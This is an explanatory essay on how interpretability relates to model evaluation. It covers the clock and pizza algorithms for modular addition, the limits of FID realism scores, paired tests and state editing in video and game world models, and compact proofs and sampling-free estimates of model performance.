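Whether two mechanisms differ can also depend on how closely one looks. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers on addition modulo 59, which keeps only the remainder after dividing the sum by 59. Clocks use addition modulo 12, so 10 + 3 = 1.

The networks usually represent numbers as points on circles. On a circle of 12 numbers, each step is 30 degrees, so 10 is at 300 degrees and 3 is at 90. The clock algorithm adds the angles to get 390 degrees, which is the same direction as 30 degrees, the position of 1. The pizza algorithm takes the midpoint of the two points, which lies inside the circle at an angle of 15 degrees, and doubles that angle to get 30 degrees.

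If w is the angle of one step, the logit for a candidate answer c to a + b is

clock: cos(w(a + b - c))

pizza: |cos(w(a - b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b - c))

Both formulas normally give their largest value at the right answer. The extra factor in the pizza formula is the midpoint's distance from the centre, which is 0.26 for 10 and 3. 1 and 7 are opposite each other, so their midpoint is the centre, the factor is 0 and every answer gets the same score. The networks avoid this problem by combining several circles that arrange the numbers differently.

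The clock algorithm requires multiplication, which attention can supply. The pizza algorithm needs only absolute values, which an MLP can easily compute. Zhong and colleagues found the clock algorithm in a transformer with ordinary attention and the pizza algorithm in one whose attention weights were constant. Both types of network reached 100% accuracy. When the researchers kept only three circles, the clock network still scored 100%, but the pizza network dropped to 91.4%.

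McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that the clock and the pizza are versions of one algorithm and differ only in how they carry out its steps. They compare the algorithm to the Chinese remainder theorem, by which several remainders together identify a number. For example, 10 is the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. Each circle in the networks similarly narrows the answer to a group of candidates, though less sharply, and the groups together identify one answer.

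Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) go further in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, disputing that the steps differ much. They compared hundreds of trained networks and found nearly the same first-layer geometry in those with ordinary attention and those with constant attention. Even a clock network published by Zhong and colleagues had the disc-shaped arrangement expected of a pizza network. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the clock is possible in theory but does not arise naturally, at least in the architectures they studied.

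Zhong and colleagues introduced measures that are still in use. One of these, distance irrelevance, is high when the right answer's logit does not depend on the difference between a and b. They reported 0.85 for their clock network and 0.17 for their pizza network. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) reports values of 0.976 to 0.990 for networks trained with several learning rules, well above the 0.6 cut-off for pizza networks. Such logits fit the clock formula, but they do not show how the earlier layers produced them.

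The networks have the same input-output table and, if McCracken and colleagues are right, the same general strategy, but they can still differ in how their logits depend on the inputs. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) examines a lower level, how the MLP doubles an angle. A claim that two models "use the same algorithm" is incomplete unless it names the level. For someone who wants to shrink a network by removing circles, the logit level matters, since that is where the pizza algorithm's extra factor appears.

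### Same answers, different evidence

Outsiders cannot inspect the activations of most commercial models, but they can change a prompt and watch the output. In *Surrogate Fidelity*, Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) used this method to ask when an explanation found in an open model also holds for a closed one. They compared eleven models from the Llama, Qwen, GPT and Gemini families on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages. For each prompt, they recorded the log-odds, which is the difference between the logits of the two answers. They then deleted one sentence at a time and recorded how much the log-odds changed.

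For each pair of models, the squared correlation, r², is 1 if a straight line perfectly predicts one model's values from the other's. The median r² was 0.718 for the log-odds and 0.451 for the effects of deletions. Noise explains only part of the shortfall for deletions, since repeated measurements put the highest achievable r² at 0.913 or more. For deletions of single words, the median fell to 0.168.

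These figures suggest that models agree more about answers than about the evidence for them, but much of the gap comes from pooling questions whose answer is yes with questions whose answer is no. Suppose half the questions are of each kind, and two models' log-odds average +5 on the yes questions and -5 on the no questions, varying independently around those averages with variance 4. The correlation is then 25 / (25 + 4) = 0.86, and r² is 0.74, although the models' log-odds are unrelated within each kind of question. Deletion effects are differences between two log-odds from the same prompt, so these averages largely cancel.

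Chlenski and colleagues ran the comparison separately for questions whose right answer was yes and those whose right answer was no. For the yes questions, the medians were 0.498 for log-odds and 0.428 for deletions. For the no questions, they were 0.407 and 0.429. On questions that both models got right, their responses to deletions agreed more than their log-odds did, though restricting the data to these questions also narrows the range of the log-odds. The models still respond quite differently to deletions, and a similar score does not rule this out.

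Models with similar average attention patterns can still work differently inside. Between open models, these patterns had a median r² of 0.904, but one model's attention explained almost none of the variation in another's deletion effects (0.002). Deleting part of a prompt creates a new and sometimes odd prompt. Two models that react differently to it compute different functions, unlike the two copying networks, but the deletions do not show which internal mechanism is responsible.

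One model can still be a useful guide to another. On a third of prompts, a single sentence in the passage strongly supported the answer of Qwen 2.5-14B, an open model. Qwen identified the sentence that most influenced OpenAI's GPT-4o in 82% of those cases, compared with 63% for choosing by word overlap. On the other two-thirds of prompts, Qwen was right 47% of the time.

### When a user would notice

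A user can usually ignore how a fixed model works inside if its inputs are like those in a representative test. The two copying networks copy equally well, and a tidier hidden layer would not improve their output.

Two models with the same score can behave differently on new inputs if the test cannot distinguish the functions they have learned. For example, models trained to check whether parentheses match have agreed on familiar data and diverged on new data. In such cases, an internal difference is a reason to test more widely, but it is not enough alone to predict which model will do better.

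Further training can reveal a difference between networks that compute the same function. Suppose that a developer trains only the second layer of each copying network to change its output for (0, 1). In a gradient step, the change in the output for another input is proportional to the dot product of the two inputs' hidden vectors. In the original network, the hidden vectors for (0, 1) and (1, 0) have a dot product of 0, so the output for (1, 0) does not change. In the transformed network, their dot product is 3, and the dot product of the hidden vector for (0, 1) with itself is 10, so the output for (1, 0) changes by 30% as much as the output for (0, 1).

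Editing a network's activations raises the same problem. Setting the first hidden unit to zero leaves the original network's output for (0, 1) unchanged but changes the transformed network's output to (-3, 1). An ablation study would therefore give different results for two networks of equal quality, and an edit developed on one could damage the other. A developer choosing between models to fine-tune or edit should make a trial change to each and test the results, including on inputs that the change was not meant to affect.

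## How do realism scores relate to what happens inside a generative model?

A generative model produces new images, video or text that resemble its training data. To compute the Fréchet inception distance (FID), the widely used realism score for images, an evaluator runs a set of real images and a set of generated ones through Inception, an image classifier trained on the labelled photographs of the ImageNet dataset, and records 2,048 activations for each image. The score is

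FID = |mu_r - mu_g|^2 + Tr(S_r + S_g - 2(S_r S_g)^(1/2))

Here mu_r and mu_g are the average activation vectors of the real and the generated images. S_r and S_g are their covariance matrices, which record how much each activation varies and how the activations vary together. Tr adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix, and the power 1/2 means the matrix square root. The FID is 0 when both the averages and the covariances match, and lower values are better.

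With a single activation, the covariance matrix is just the variance. Suppose that the activation has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 on real images, and a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 2 on generated ones. Then

FID = (0 - 1)^2 + (1 + 4 - 2 × 2) = 1 + 1 = 2

The first term measures the shift in the mean and the second the difference in spread.

FID is computed from Inception's activations. It uses the generator's images but not the generator's own activations, so two generators that produce the same images get the same FID even if they work differently inside.

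### What the FID can miss

Two sets of activations can have the same mean and covariance but very different distributions. If a real activation follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, a generator whose images give -1 or +1 equally often matches both numbers and gets a perfect FID. In *What FID Hides*, Chen (2026) started with 512 images of random noise and adjusted their pixels until the mean and covariance of their Inception activations came close to those of ImageNet photographs. The results still looked like noise, but their FID was 24.7, better than the 58.6 for 512 real photographs that were not in the reference set.

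The real photographs scored so badly because 512 images are too few to estimate the covariances of 2,048 activations, and the sampling error adds to the distance. In another experiment, Chen compared real images with other real images and got an FID of 24.3 with 2,000 images in each set and 1.99 with 25,000. Two FIDs are therefore comparable only if they come from sets of the same size. Even with larger sets, FID does not detect differences that leave the mean and covariance unchanged. An artificial set of activations in two clusters, with the same mean and covariance as the real ones, scored 24.5 and 2.00 at these two sizes, almost the same as real images.

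The FID also ignores the direction of a difference in spread. In the one-activation example, swapping the two standard deviations leaves the score at 2. But if the spread is too wide, the generator is producing images unlike any in the real set, and if it is too narrow, the generator keeps producing similar images, which is called mode collapse. Chen proposes a statistical test that identifies the direction. On two image generators, it detected the loss of variety that occurs when users turn up guidance, a setting that makes images follow the requested class more closely.

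Chen's noise images show that a low FID does not guarantee realism. But they came from a procedure that optimised the quantities used to compute FID, and a generator trained in the usual way may never produce anything like them.

In *Benchmarking the Alignment of Data-Quality Metrics, Human Judgment and Land-Cover Segmentation Performance*, Çağlar and Temizel (2026) tested the FID under more ordinary conditions. They altered real satellite images of Türkiye and computed the FID of each altered set against other real images of the country. They also asked people whether an image and its altered version showed the same scene.

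| Alteration | FID | Correct human answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.09 | 97.13% |
| Crop and resize | 2.28 | 90.44% |
| Flip | 2.33 | 91.80% |
| Rotation | 36.51 | 94.05% |
| Noise | 54.98 | 79.20% |
| Several combined | 89.86 | 56.63% |

Noise and the combined alterations raised the FID most and caused the most human errors. Rotation multiplied the FID by 17 but caused fewer human errors than flipping did. Çağlar and Temizel suspect that Inception is sensitive to orientation, but that can't be the whole explanation, since flipping also changes the orientation and barely moved the FID. Their "rotation" also shifted and rescaled the images, and rotating a square image within its frame usually leaves empty corners, which Inception might detect. Recognising a scene is also a different task from judging whether it looks real, so the table does not directly compare two measures of realism.

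The study also collected realism ratings on a scale from 1 to 5. Images of Türkiye from StyleGAN3, an image generator, averaged 3.43 and had an FID of 16.85. Real images of South Korea averaged 3.42 but had an FID of 54.14, because the reference images showed Türkiye. FID measures how closely images resemble a particular reference set, so real images from somewhere else can score worse than synthetic ones.

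Neither measure reliably predicted how useful the images were for training. Çağlar and Temizel trained networks to label types of land cover and graded them with the F1 score, which combines missed and false detections. Real images alone gave 76.5. Adding images from another generator, with an FID of 72.23 and a realism rating of 2.96, raised this to 77.6, a small gain given the reported variations of 0.4 and 0.7 points on the two scores. FID was a better guide when the networks trained only on synthetic images. That generator's images gave 54.3, while the two StyleGAN3 sets, with FIDs of about 17, gave 73.2 and 74.8.

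### Convincing videos that ignore the prompt

Some developers want to use video generators as simulators, for example to train robots or to compare the possible actions of a self-driving car. Such a model has to respond correctly to changes in its input, and a realism score computed over a whole set of videos cannot test this. Suppose a model generates a hard stop whenever gentle braking is requested, and gentle braking whenever a hard stop is requested. If both requests are equally common, its videos have the same distribution as those of a model that always brakes as requested. The two models then get the same realism score, apart from sampling error, even though every response from the first model is wrong.

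In *What-If World*, Cai, Song and colleagues (2026) tested models' responses to 319 pairs of prompts. Both prompts in a pair start from the same real frame, taken from a driving or robot-arm dataset, and differ in one physical detail, such as how hard a car accelerates. Neither prompt mentions the outcome. This matters because a generated apple may fall because the model has captured the physics of the scene or only because the prompt specified the fall, as Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Mechanistic View on Video Generation as World Models*.

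Gemini 3.1 Pro, a Google model that can analyse video, judged the results. It first checked whether each video followed the prompt, obeyed basic physics and kept the scene stable. It then compared the two videos, repeating these checks and also checking whether the outcomes differed in the right direction. On 421 samples, its judgements matched human labels 82.3% of the time, close to the 84.0% agreement between people.

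Of the nine models, Grok Imagine had the highest average on the paired checks, 51.7%. The four open-source models averaged 27.8%. Seedance 2.0 was the best on single videos, with 69.5%, but came third on pairs, with 41.8%. The models did best when the change had an obvious visual effect. Outcomes differed correctly in 40.4% of the pairs that varied the force or degree of an action, compared with 14.2% for surface friction and 7.4% for the mass of an object.

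Cai and colleagues conclude that paired tests measure something that single-video tests miss. But part of the drop in scores is expected, because both videos in a pair must pass. Grok Imagine followed the prompt in 69.2% of single videos. If its successes were independent, both videos in a pair would follow the prompt 48% of the time (0.692 × 0.692), and its paired score was 49.2%. HunyuanVideo-1.5 passed on physics in 64.4% of single videos, so the same calculation gives about 41% for pairs, but it scored 12.2%.

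In 314 pairs, both videos passed every individual check. Of these pairs, 8.3% still failed to show the correct difference in outcomes, and 13.1% failed the paired physics check. No single-video test could catch these failures, and they would mislead a planner that relied on the model to compare two actions. They account for only a small part of the low paired scores, since most failing pairs contained a video that was faulty by itself.

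The two kinds of score also rank the models similarly. The rank correlation between them, calculated from the published averages of the nine models, is 0.87, on a scale from -1 for opposite orders to 1 for identical ones. By contrast, Physics-IQ, a 2025 benchmark by Motamed and colleagues that compares generated continuations of filmed physical events with what really happened, found that the models it tested had severely limited physical understanding, which was unrelated to how realistic their videos looked. The results may differ because the single-video average in What-If World already includes physics and adherence to the prompt, whereas Physics-IQ scored visual realism separately.

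A model that responds correctly to a change in a scene should also keep unrelated things the same. In *A Plausible Future Is Not a Causal Future*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) built 50 scenes in the 3D program Blender in which one event sets off another, as when a ball knocks over a block that hits something else. They then deleted, moved or resized one object, or changed its mass, and simulated the scene again. Comparing the two simulations shows which motion should change and which should stay the same. The nine open models they tested were weak both at changing the motion that should change and at preserving the rest.

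Even without such changes, the models often put motion in the right area at the wrong time. Li and colleagues measured overlap by dividing the area in which both the generated and the simulated video had motion by the area in which either did. The average was 0.194 when they ignored timing and 0.043 when the motion also had to occur at the same moment. A mismatch with the simulation is not always an error in physics, because the prompts in this comparison described the starting scene without saying what would happen, and a chain of collisions can sometimes unfold in several plausible ways from one frame.

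### Removing the cause of an artefact

Changing the prompt can show whether a model responds correctly, but not which internal state produces the response. *GAN Dissection* (2018), by Bau and colleagues, was an early attempt to connect a model's internal parts with the quality of its images. It studied generative adversarial networks (GANs), image generators that learn by competing with a second network trained to tell generated images from real ones.

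Bau and colleagues looked at the images that most strongly activated each unit in one layer, and picked 20 units whose images contained visible artefacts. They ablated these units by setting them to zero. On images in which the units had been highly active, this lowered the FID from about 43 to 27, while ablating 20 randomly chosen units left it at 43. Human judges also tended to prefer the repaired images to the originals.

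The comparison with random units is good evidence that the selected units contributed to the artefacts, and the human judgements make it unlikely that the ablation merely exploited a weakness of the FID. The improvement was measured on images chosen because they were likely to have artefacts, so it would probably be smaller over all the generator's images. The experiment also provides little evidence about how the generator composes a good picture, since it located only the source of a particular fault.

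### Setting the state of a simulated world

A conventional simulator has an explicit state, such as the position of every object, which users can read and change. Learned world models rarely give users this access. *From Generation to Simulation* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) examined 163 papers that present such models and found only 6 with an interface for querying the state of objects or physical parameters while the model runs. Researchers who want to change the state of the other models have to find it in the activations.

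Brodjian, Hobley and Perona (2026), in *When Generative Models Act as Simulators*, investigated when this is possible. They trained transformers of the same design on two kinds of world. One was the board game Othello, in which players capture the opponent's tokens by enclosing them in a line and flipping them to their own colour. The Othello model received only a sequence of moves and learned to predict the next one. The other world, Rayworld, contains two moving discs viewed along a fan of rays, so each frame is a single row of brightness values.

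To test an edit, Brodjian and colleagues changed the state in a real simulator, for instance by flipping one token, and computed what should happen next. They then tried two ways of making the corresponding change in the model's activations. One was steering, in which they trained probes to read the state from the activations, then shifted the activations until the probes gave the new state. The other was an inverse map, in which they trained a small network to convert the simulator's state into activations, then overwrote one layer with its output.

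They scored each edit using only the parts of the prediction that should change. If d_old is the distance between the model's new prediction and the outcome without the edit, and d_new is its distance from the correct outcome after the edit, then

Edit Index = (d_old - d_new) / (d_old + d_new)

The index runs from -1, where nothing has changed, to +1, where the prediction matches the edited world. Brodjian and colleagues counted an edit as successful if the index reached +0.4 and the error over the whole output fell by at least a quarter. At +0.4, the prediction is 2.3 times as close to the new outcome as to the old one. The table shows the index for steering with linear probes and for the inverse map. Probe skill is 1 if the probe reads the state perfectly and 0 if it does no better than a guess that ignores the model.

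| World | Linear probe skill | Steering | Inverse map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Othello | 0.975 | +0.82 | +0.81 |
| Othello, simpler placement rule | 0.947 | +0.35 | +0.66 |
| Othello, simpler placement rule, no flipping | 0.988 | -0.23 | -0.03 |
| Othello, no flipping | 1.000 | -0.95 | -0.93 |
| Rayworld, 128 rays | 0.872 | -0.10 | +0.59 |

The model whose state was easiest to read was also the hardest to edit. When tokens are placed by the standard rule but never flipped, they always end up in the same checkerboard pattern, so a token's position determines its colour. The model never needs to represent colour separately, and a probe can work it out from the moves, even in a network with random weights. Every model in the study predicted its own world well, so prediction quality did not indicate which models could be edited.

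In standard Othello, edits worked best in the middle of the network and failed in later layers. This suggests that the model compresses the moves into something like a board, then uses it to find the legal moves. The Rayworld model seems to work differently. Brodjian and colleagues decoded its intermediate activations and found a rough version of the next frame that became more exact from layer to layer. The inverse map apparently succeeds by writing part of this frame. A successful edit therefore does not prove that the model stores the positions of the discs, much as successful edits of facts in language models did not show where those facts were stored.

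Brodjian and colleagues propose that a model keeps only the distinctions it needs to predict well. To test this, they trained a Rayworld model to draw each frame from a different viewpoint, which they gave it only after it had computed its internal state. That state had to work for every possible viewpoint, so a partial picture from one was no longer enough. With 8 rays, steering with linear probes improved from +0.21 to +0.55. As the proposal predicts, this gain disappeared when the part of the model that drew the frame had access to the whole history. The improvement was smaller with 128 rays, and all these worlds are far simpler than video of real scenes.

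### Does an edit last?

The Edit Index covers only the next prediction. Many world models feed their predictions back in as input, so a correction can fade, persist or grow over later steps. In *RolloutFaith*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured this on three games for each of three world models: DIAMOND, DreamerV3 and STORM. They let a model generate four steps, intervened on the next one, and followed eight more steps without further edits. They compared the result with an unedited run that used the same actions and random noise.

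The reference intervention is a form of activation patching that replaces an activation with the one the model computes from the real observation at that moment. In one example from CoinRun, a platform game, the edit raised STORM's accuracy on the terrain from 72.2% to 96.4%. Eight steps later, accuracy in the edited run had fallen to 70.0%, slightly below its level before the edit, but it was 61.3% in the unedited run, so some of the benefit remained. The average effects across all the test events for STORM in CoinRun were smaller, with a gain of 6.17 percentage points immediately and 3.35 over the following eight steps.

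The reference edit improved later predictions in all nine combinations of model and game, though the benefit shrank over time in five of them. This shows that the edited activations influence the model's later predictions. The edit needs the real observation that the model is supposed to predict, so it is not a practical repair method. Yao and colleagues also tested ten editors that had to infer the correction without that observation. The best of these did worse than the reference edit in eight of the nine combinations, and many of the editors' effects were too small to distinguish from zero. Of the 90 combinations of editor, model and game, 68 did worse on the test data than on the data used to choose settings, and 25 went from improving predictions to worsening them.

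Yao and colleagues tested how an intervention's effect reaches later frames by restoring one component at a time to its unedited value just after the intervention. In DIAMOND, which generates each frame from the previous four, most of the effect disappeared when they restored the newest frame. In DreamerV3, it disappeared when they restored the recurrent memory, a vector that the model updates at every step. STORM carried the effect in both its current state and its stored history. An editor that targets the wrong component may improve a single frame but have little influence on later ones.

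They also trained an editor to reduce the error over the next four steps instead of the current one. In Cartpole, where the model predicts the motion of a pole on a cart, this raised DIAMOND's gain on later frames from 0.32 to 3.24 points. Later predictions improved in five of the nine combinations. In CoinRun, DIAMOND's edited frame got worse by 8.67 points and the later frames by 1.17, so training on future steps did not reliably produce better edits.

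### Believable people

Social scientists face a similar problem when they use language models to simulate people. *Mechanism Plausibility in Generative Agent-Based Modeling* (Zhao, Pham and Vincent, 2026) distinguishes between reproducing a social phenomenon and showing how it could arise. For example, a simulation might produce political polarisation because its agents influence one another as people do, or because the model was trained on many stories in which groups polarise.

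Zhao and colleagues cite an April 2025 review which found that recent evaluations often relied on some form of believability, such as asking people whether a human had written an agent's dialogue. Like the FID, these evaluations compare generated outputs with real ones. Zhao and colleagues also cite the philosopher Carl Craver's example of two sticks marked with logarithmic scales, which can simulate human skill at multiplication although most people do not multiply that way.

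Believability may be enough for a simulation that only illustrates a possibility, and a check against observed outcomes may be enough for predictions in familiar conditions. Zhao and colleagues object to using the same evidence to forecast the effect of a new policy. The policy may change the conditions under which the simulation resembled people, and without a plausible mechanism there is little reason to expect it to keep resembling them.

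Researchers can also intervene on a model's activations when it simulates people. In *Interpreting and Steering LLM Agents for Social Simulations*, Fan, Murugan and colleagues (2026) had agents based on Llama-3.3-70B choose between a guaranteed 50 tokens and a 50% chance of a prize whose size varied. At a prize of 100 tokens, both options pay the same on average, so an agent that gambles only for a much larger prize is averse to risk. Fan and colleagues changed the agents' choices by amplifying a sparse-autoencoder feature related to risk, or by steering along the direction of a probe trained on risky and safe choices. Both methods generally controlled the agents better than a simple instruction to act as a risk-taking person. The advantage narrowed when the prompts included worked examples or asked for step-by-step reasoning.

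These interventions are evidence about what drives the model's choices. To claim that the same thing drives human choices, a researcher would need separate evidence from people. For example, the researcher could test whether the agents and human participants respond alike when the odds change in ways that were not used to tune the agents.

### When realism and mechanism conflict

A model can have a low FID and still respond poorly to changed prompts, for example by drawing convincing traffic but ignoring how hard the driver brakes. Realism scores can conflict with a claim about the model's mechanism only if that claim predicts a change in realism. Bau and colleagues made such a claim. If certain units cause artefacts, ablating them should make the images more realistic. Ablation did improve the FID, and human judges also found the images more realistic.

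If the FID had stayed the same, the reason could have been that the units did not cause the artefacts, that other units took over after the ablation, or that the FID was insensitive to that type of artefact. Human judges could have helped to distinguish these explanations. If they had seen an improvement that the FID missed, the score would have been at fault. If they had seen none, the claim that the units caused the artefacts would have been in doubt, at least until someone had checked whether other units had taken over.

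For most other mechanisms, a realism score is more useful as a check for side effects. Suppose a researcher believes a video model has an internal state for braking force, and raises it while the prompt still asks for gentle braking. If the researcher is right, the car should stop in a shorter distance, but there is no reason to expect the video to look more or less real. If the car stops sooner and the video looks as good as before, the edit supports the researcher's claim. If the road also dissolves, the edit may have pushed the activations into a range that never occurs in normal use, and the shorter distance could be part of the damage. Brodjian and colleagues guard against this by requiring the whole prediction to improve, as well as the part that the edit targets.

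## Can knowing a mechanism yield a guaranteed performance figure?

A benchmark score comes from a sample of inputs, so it leaves some doubt about the rest. If a task has a finite number of possible inputs, an evaluator can remove the doubt by running the model on all of them. The record of those runs is a proof of the model's accuracy, but a very long one. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, asked whether knowing how a model works could make the proof shorter. They wanted statements of the form

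accuracy of M over all inputs ≥ b

where a program computes b from the model's weights. A separate mathematical argument establishes that, for any model of the same design, the program never returns more than the true accuracy. If the researchers have misunderstood the model, b may be uselessly low, but it cannot be too high.

### Finding the largest of four numbers

Gross and colleagues' main test case was a transformer that reads four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and should output the largest. There are 64^4 = 16,777,216 possible inputs. The model has one layer with a single attention head, no MLP, and 8,320 weights. They trained 151 of these models from different random starting points, and the average accuracy was 99.92%.

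The model gives its answer at the last position, and three groups of weights contribute to it. The query-key (QK) circuit sets how much attention the last position pays to each of the four numbers. The output-value (OV) circuit determines how each attended number changes the logits. A direct path carries the last number to the logits without passing through the attention head. Researchers multiply the matrices in each group to get tables of how every number affects attention and the logits, without running the model.

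The tables showed a simple mechanism. Increasing a number by 1 multiplies the attention it receives by about 3.4, so the head attends mostly to the largest number. The OV circuit then copies the attended number by raising its logit more than any other. Copying is unreliable for numbers below about 7, but only one input in 7,000 consists entirely of such numbers. The direct path and the order of the numbers have little effect.

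### From cases to bounds

Knowing these three paths already removes most of the cases. Take the input 50, 30, 40, 20 and compare the logit of the right answer, 50, with that of one wrong answer. The head's output is an average weighted by attention. Multiplying the logit difference by the total of the unnormalised attention weights does not change its sign, and leaves a sum with one term for each number:

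T(50) + T(30) + T(40) + T(20)

If we ignore order, each term depends only on its own number, the last number and the wrong answer under comparison. The sum is the average of

T(50) + 2T(30) + T(20) and T(50) + 2T(40) + T(20)

so if both of these are positive, the original sum is positive too. A model that is right on 50, 30, 30, 20 and on 50, 40, 40, 20 must therefore be right on the original input. The researchers only have to check inputs with at most three distinct numbers, and they allow for order by assuming the worst one. The number of cases now grows with the cube of the vocabulary size instead of its fourth power. If a simpler input fails the check, every input that relies on it counts as wrong, even if the model gets it right.

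To shorten the proof further, researchers have to use the rest of the mechanism to avoid checking every combination of three numbers. Numbers far below the maximum get so little attention that researchers can assume the worst OV effect any of them could have. They also assume the worst case for the direct path. In some strategies, they also replace the attention table with a single pattern, in which larger numbers get more attention whatever the last number is, and bound the resulting error.

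Taking the worst case of each part separately can make the guaranteed bound much weaker than necessary. Suppose two contributions to a logit difference depend on the same number y. For y = 1, the first is 10 and the second lies between -1 and 1. For y = 2, the first is 0 and the second lies between 9 and 11. The true total is never below 9, but the separate minimums, 0 and -1, give a bound of -1, which is too low to guarantee a correct answer. Moving the second contribution's average for each y into the first fixes this. The first is then 10 in both cases, the remainder is at worst -1, and the bound is 9. When Gross and colleagues left this step out of one of their shorter proofs, the average guaranteed accuracy fell from 70.2% to 34.9%.

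### Length against tightness

Gross and colleagues compared 102 proof strategies, 100 of which avoid the cubic step. The table gives averages over the 151 models for three of the strategies. The unexplained dimensions are the free parameters that remain under the structure the proof assumes. Enumeration assumes no structure, so it leaves 64 logits for each of the 64^4 inputs.

| Proof strategy | Arithmetic operations | Unexplained dimensions | Guaranteed accuracy |
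|---|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 2^47 (141 trillion) | 2^30 | 99.92% |
| Cubic | 2^25 (34 million) | 2^14 | 95.31% |
| Sub-cubic | 2^21 (2 million) | 2^13 | 70.2% |

Shorter proofs gave looser bounds and required more knowledge of the mechanism to give any useful bound. Gross and colleagues also checked the approach on 604 other models that handled inputs of various lengths.

The faithfulness of the explanation affected this trade-off. Proofs of the same type and length tended to give tighter bounds for models whose attention tables were closer to the single pattern "larger numbers get more attention". In the proof strategy with the clearest trend, closeness to this pattern explained 41% of the variation in the bound. Closeness measures only how well one simplification fits the weights, which is narrower than the faithfulness of a whole circuit.

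An ordinary test is a better way to measure average accuracy than the proofs are. If a model answers 10,000 randomly chosen inputs without a mistake, an evaluator can be 95% confident that its accuracy is above 99.97%. A proof removes the 5% risk of an unlucky sample, but a guarantee of 95.31% still allows almost 790,000 wrong answers. Proofs would be more valuable for failures too rare to appear in a test, but the bounds would have to be much tighter.

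### How small errors add up

No explanation matches a trained network exactly. Researchers who ablate the unexplained parts usually replace them with an average, but in a proof they have to assume the values that would hurt performance most. Suppose 100 small errors each shift a logit difference up or down by 0.1. The total shift is typically about 1 if the directions are random, but 10 if they are all the same. With a margin of 5 in favor of the right answer, the model will almost always be right, but the proof fails unless someone can show that enough of the errors cancel out.

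Gross and colleagues had this problem even in their one-layer model. Simplifying the finished attention table caused little error, but when they simplified each of the matrices that produce it and allowed for the worst combination of errors, the error limit was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, which made the accuracy bound useless. They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why noise doesn't build up from layer to layer. In that case, a better account of the algorithm would not fix the bound, and they suggest researchers may have to settle for estimates of the typical case.

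### Proofs for other networks

*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) applied compact proofs to 100 networks with one hidden layer. Each network receives two reorderings of five items and should output the result of doing one after the other. There are 120 possible reorderings, which give 14,400 input pairs.

For each network, the researchers built an idealised version that follows their explanation exactly. Its symmetry guarantees that the right answer's logit leads by the same margin on every pair, so checking one pair is enough. They then calculated how far the real network's logits could be from the ideal ones. If the ideal margin is 5 and these differences can change it by at most 3, the real network must also be right.

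The proof took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for running every input. It guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks, but the average guarantee was only 50.4% because many of the others got 0%. The networks' actual average accuracy, measured by running every input, was 100%. The researchers found that many of the networks with poor bounds departed from the explanation, for instance because they lacked some of the neurons it requires. Among the 55% of networks where the researchers found no such departure, the average guarantee was 91.7%.

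An older explanation of the same task produced a bound of 0% for every network. Wu and colleagues do not take this as strong evidence against the explanation, since they may have made needlessly pessimistic assumptions when turning it into a proof. A tight bound is much better evidence for an explanation than a loose bound is against it. They also took a network for which the older explanation could not be true and repeated the causal interventions that earlier researchers had used to support it. The results were still consistent with that explanation.

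*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) presents compact proofs as a way to grade explanations on accuracy and simplicity. The same bound is a poor grade for a model, because two group networks with perfect accuracy can get bounds of 100% and 0%. When comparing explanations, Gross and colleagues divide the bound by the model's true accuracy, so that a weak model does not make its explanation look bad.

MLP layers are harder to simplify than attention. *Modular addition without black-boxes* found that the neurons in one such layer approximate the area under a curve, each supplying one rectangle. Because the curve's slope is never more than 2, the researchers could bound the error using only the weights. The bound was 48% to 70% of the average size of the correct value, depending on the circle of numbers involved, while the actual error was 3% to 5%. The bound covers only one step of the computation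 and does not guarantee any particular accuracy for the model.

For larger models, researchers have proved guarantees about explanations rather than accuracy. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) presents algorithms that find circuits guaranteed to agree with a model throughout a continuous region of inputs. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) studied sparse autoencoders in GPT-2, along with similar networks that imitate its MLP layers. They calculated an upper limit on how far each replacement could deviate from the original layer on activations close to those of a given sentence and its paraphrases. Retraining one layer's autoencoder lowered this limit by about 90%.

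Ladner and Althoff treat each layer separately because their verification tools "do not scale yet to the full model". They set the range of activations at each layer from samples and have not proved that every paraphrase stays within it. Even a complete proof would not show whether the model performs well. Replacing a single word with a synonym changed GPT-2's own next-token prediction in 21% of cases.

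### Estimates that compete with sampling

The Alignment Research Center aims for accurate estimates instead of proofs. Its post *Competing with sampling* gives an example of why this could be worthwhile. Suppose a catastrophe requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million. The chance of all three is 10^-18, and random testing would need about 10^18 samples to detect it. Someone who knows the conditions are independent can estimate each probability separately, with about 3 million samples in total, and multiply the results. If the conditions are in fact linked, the estimate could be far too low, and the calculation would not reveal the error.

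ARC conjectures that someone who knows a network's structure can always make an estimate at least as accurate as one from random sampling, using the same amount of computation. The estimate must be "mechanistic", though ARC has no formal definition of the word. It roughly means that the method may not assume that untested inputs behave like tested ones.

A neuron's average output can sometimes be calculated without sampling. If a neuron's input follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and it outputs max(x, 0), its average output is 1/√(2π), or about 0.399. An average of 10,000 random draws would typically miss this by about 0.006. The calculation is harder for the next layer, because its inputs are mixtures of such outputs and don't exactly follow a bell curve.

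In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) extended the calculation to whole networks. Their method carries a summary of the activations from layer to layer. The summary starts with means and covariances, and versions that use more compute add higher-order terms that describe departures from a bell curve. They tested the method on MLPs with random, untrained weights and up to 256 neurons per layer.

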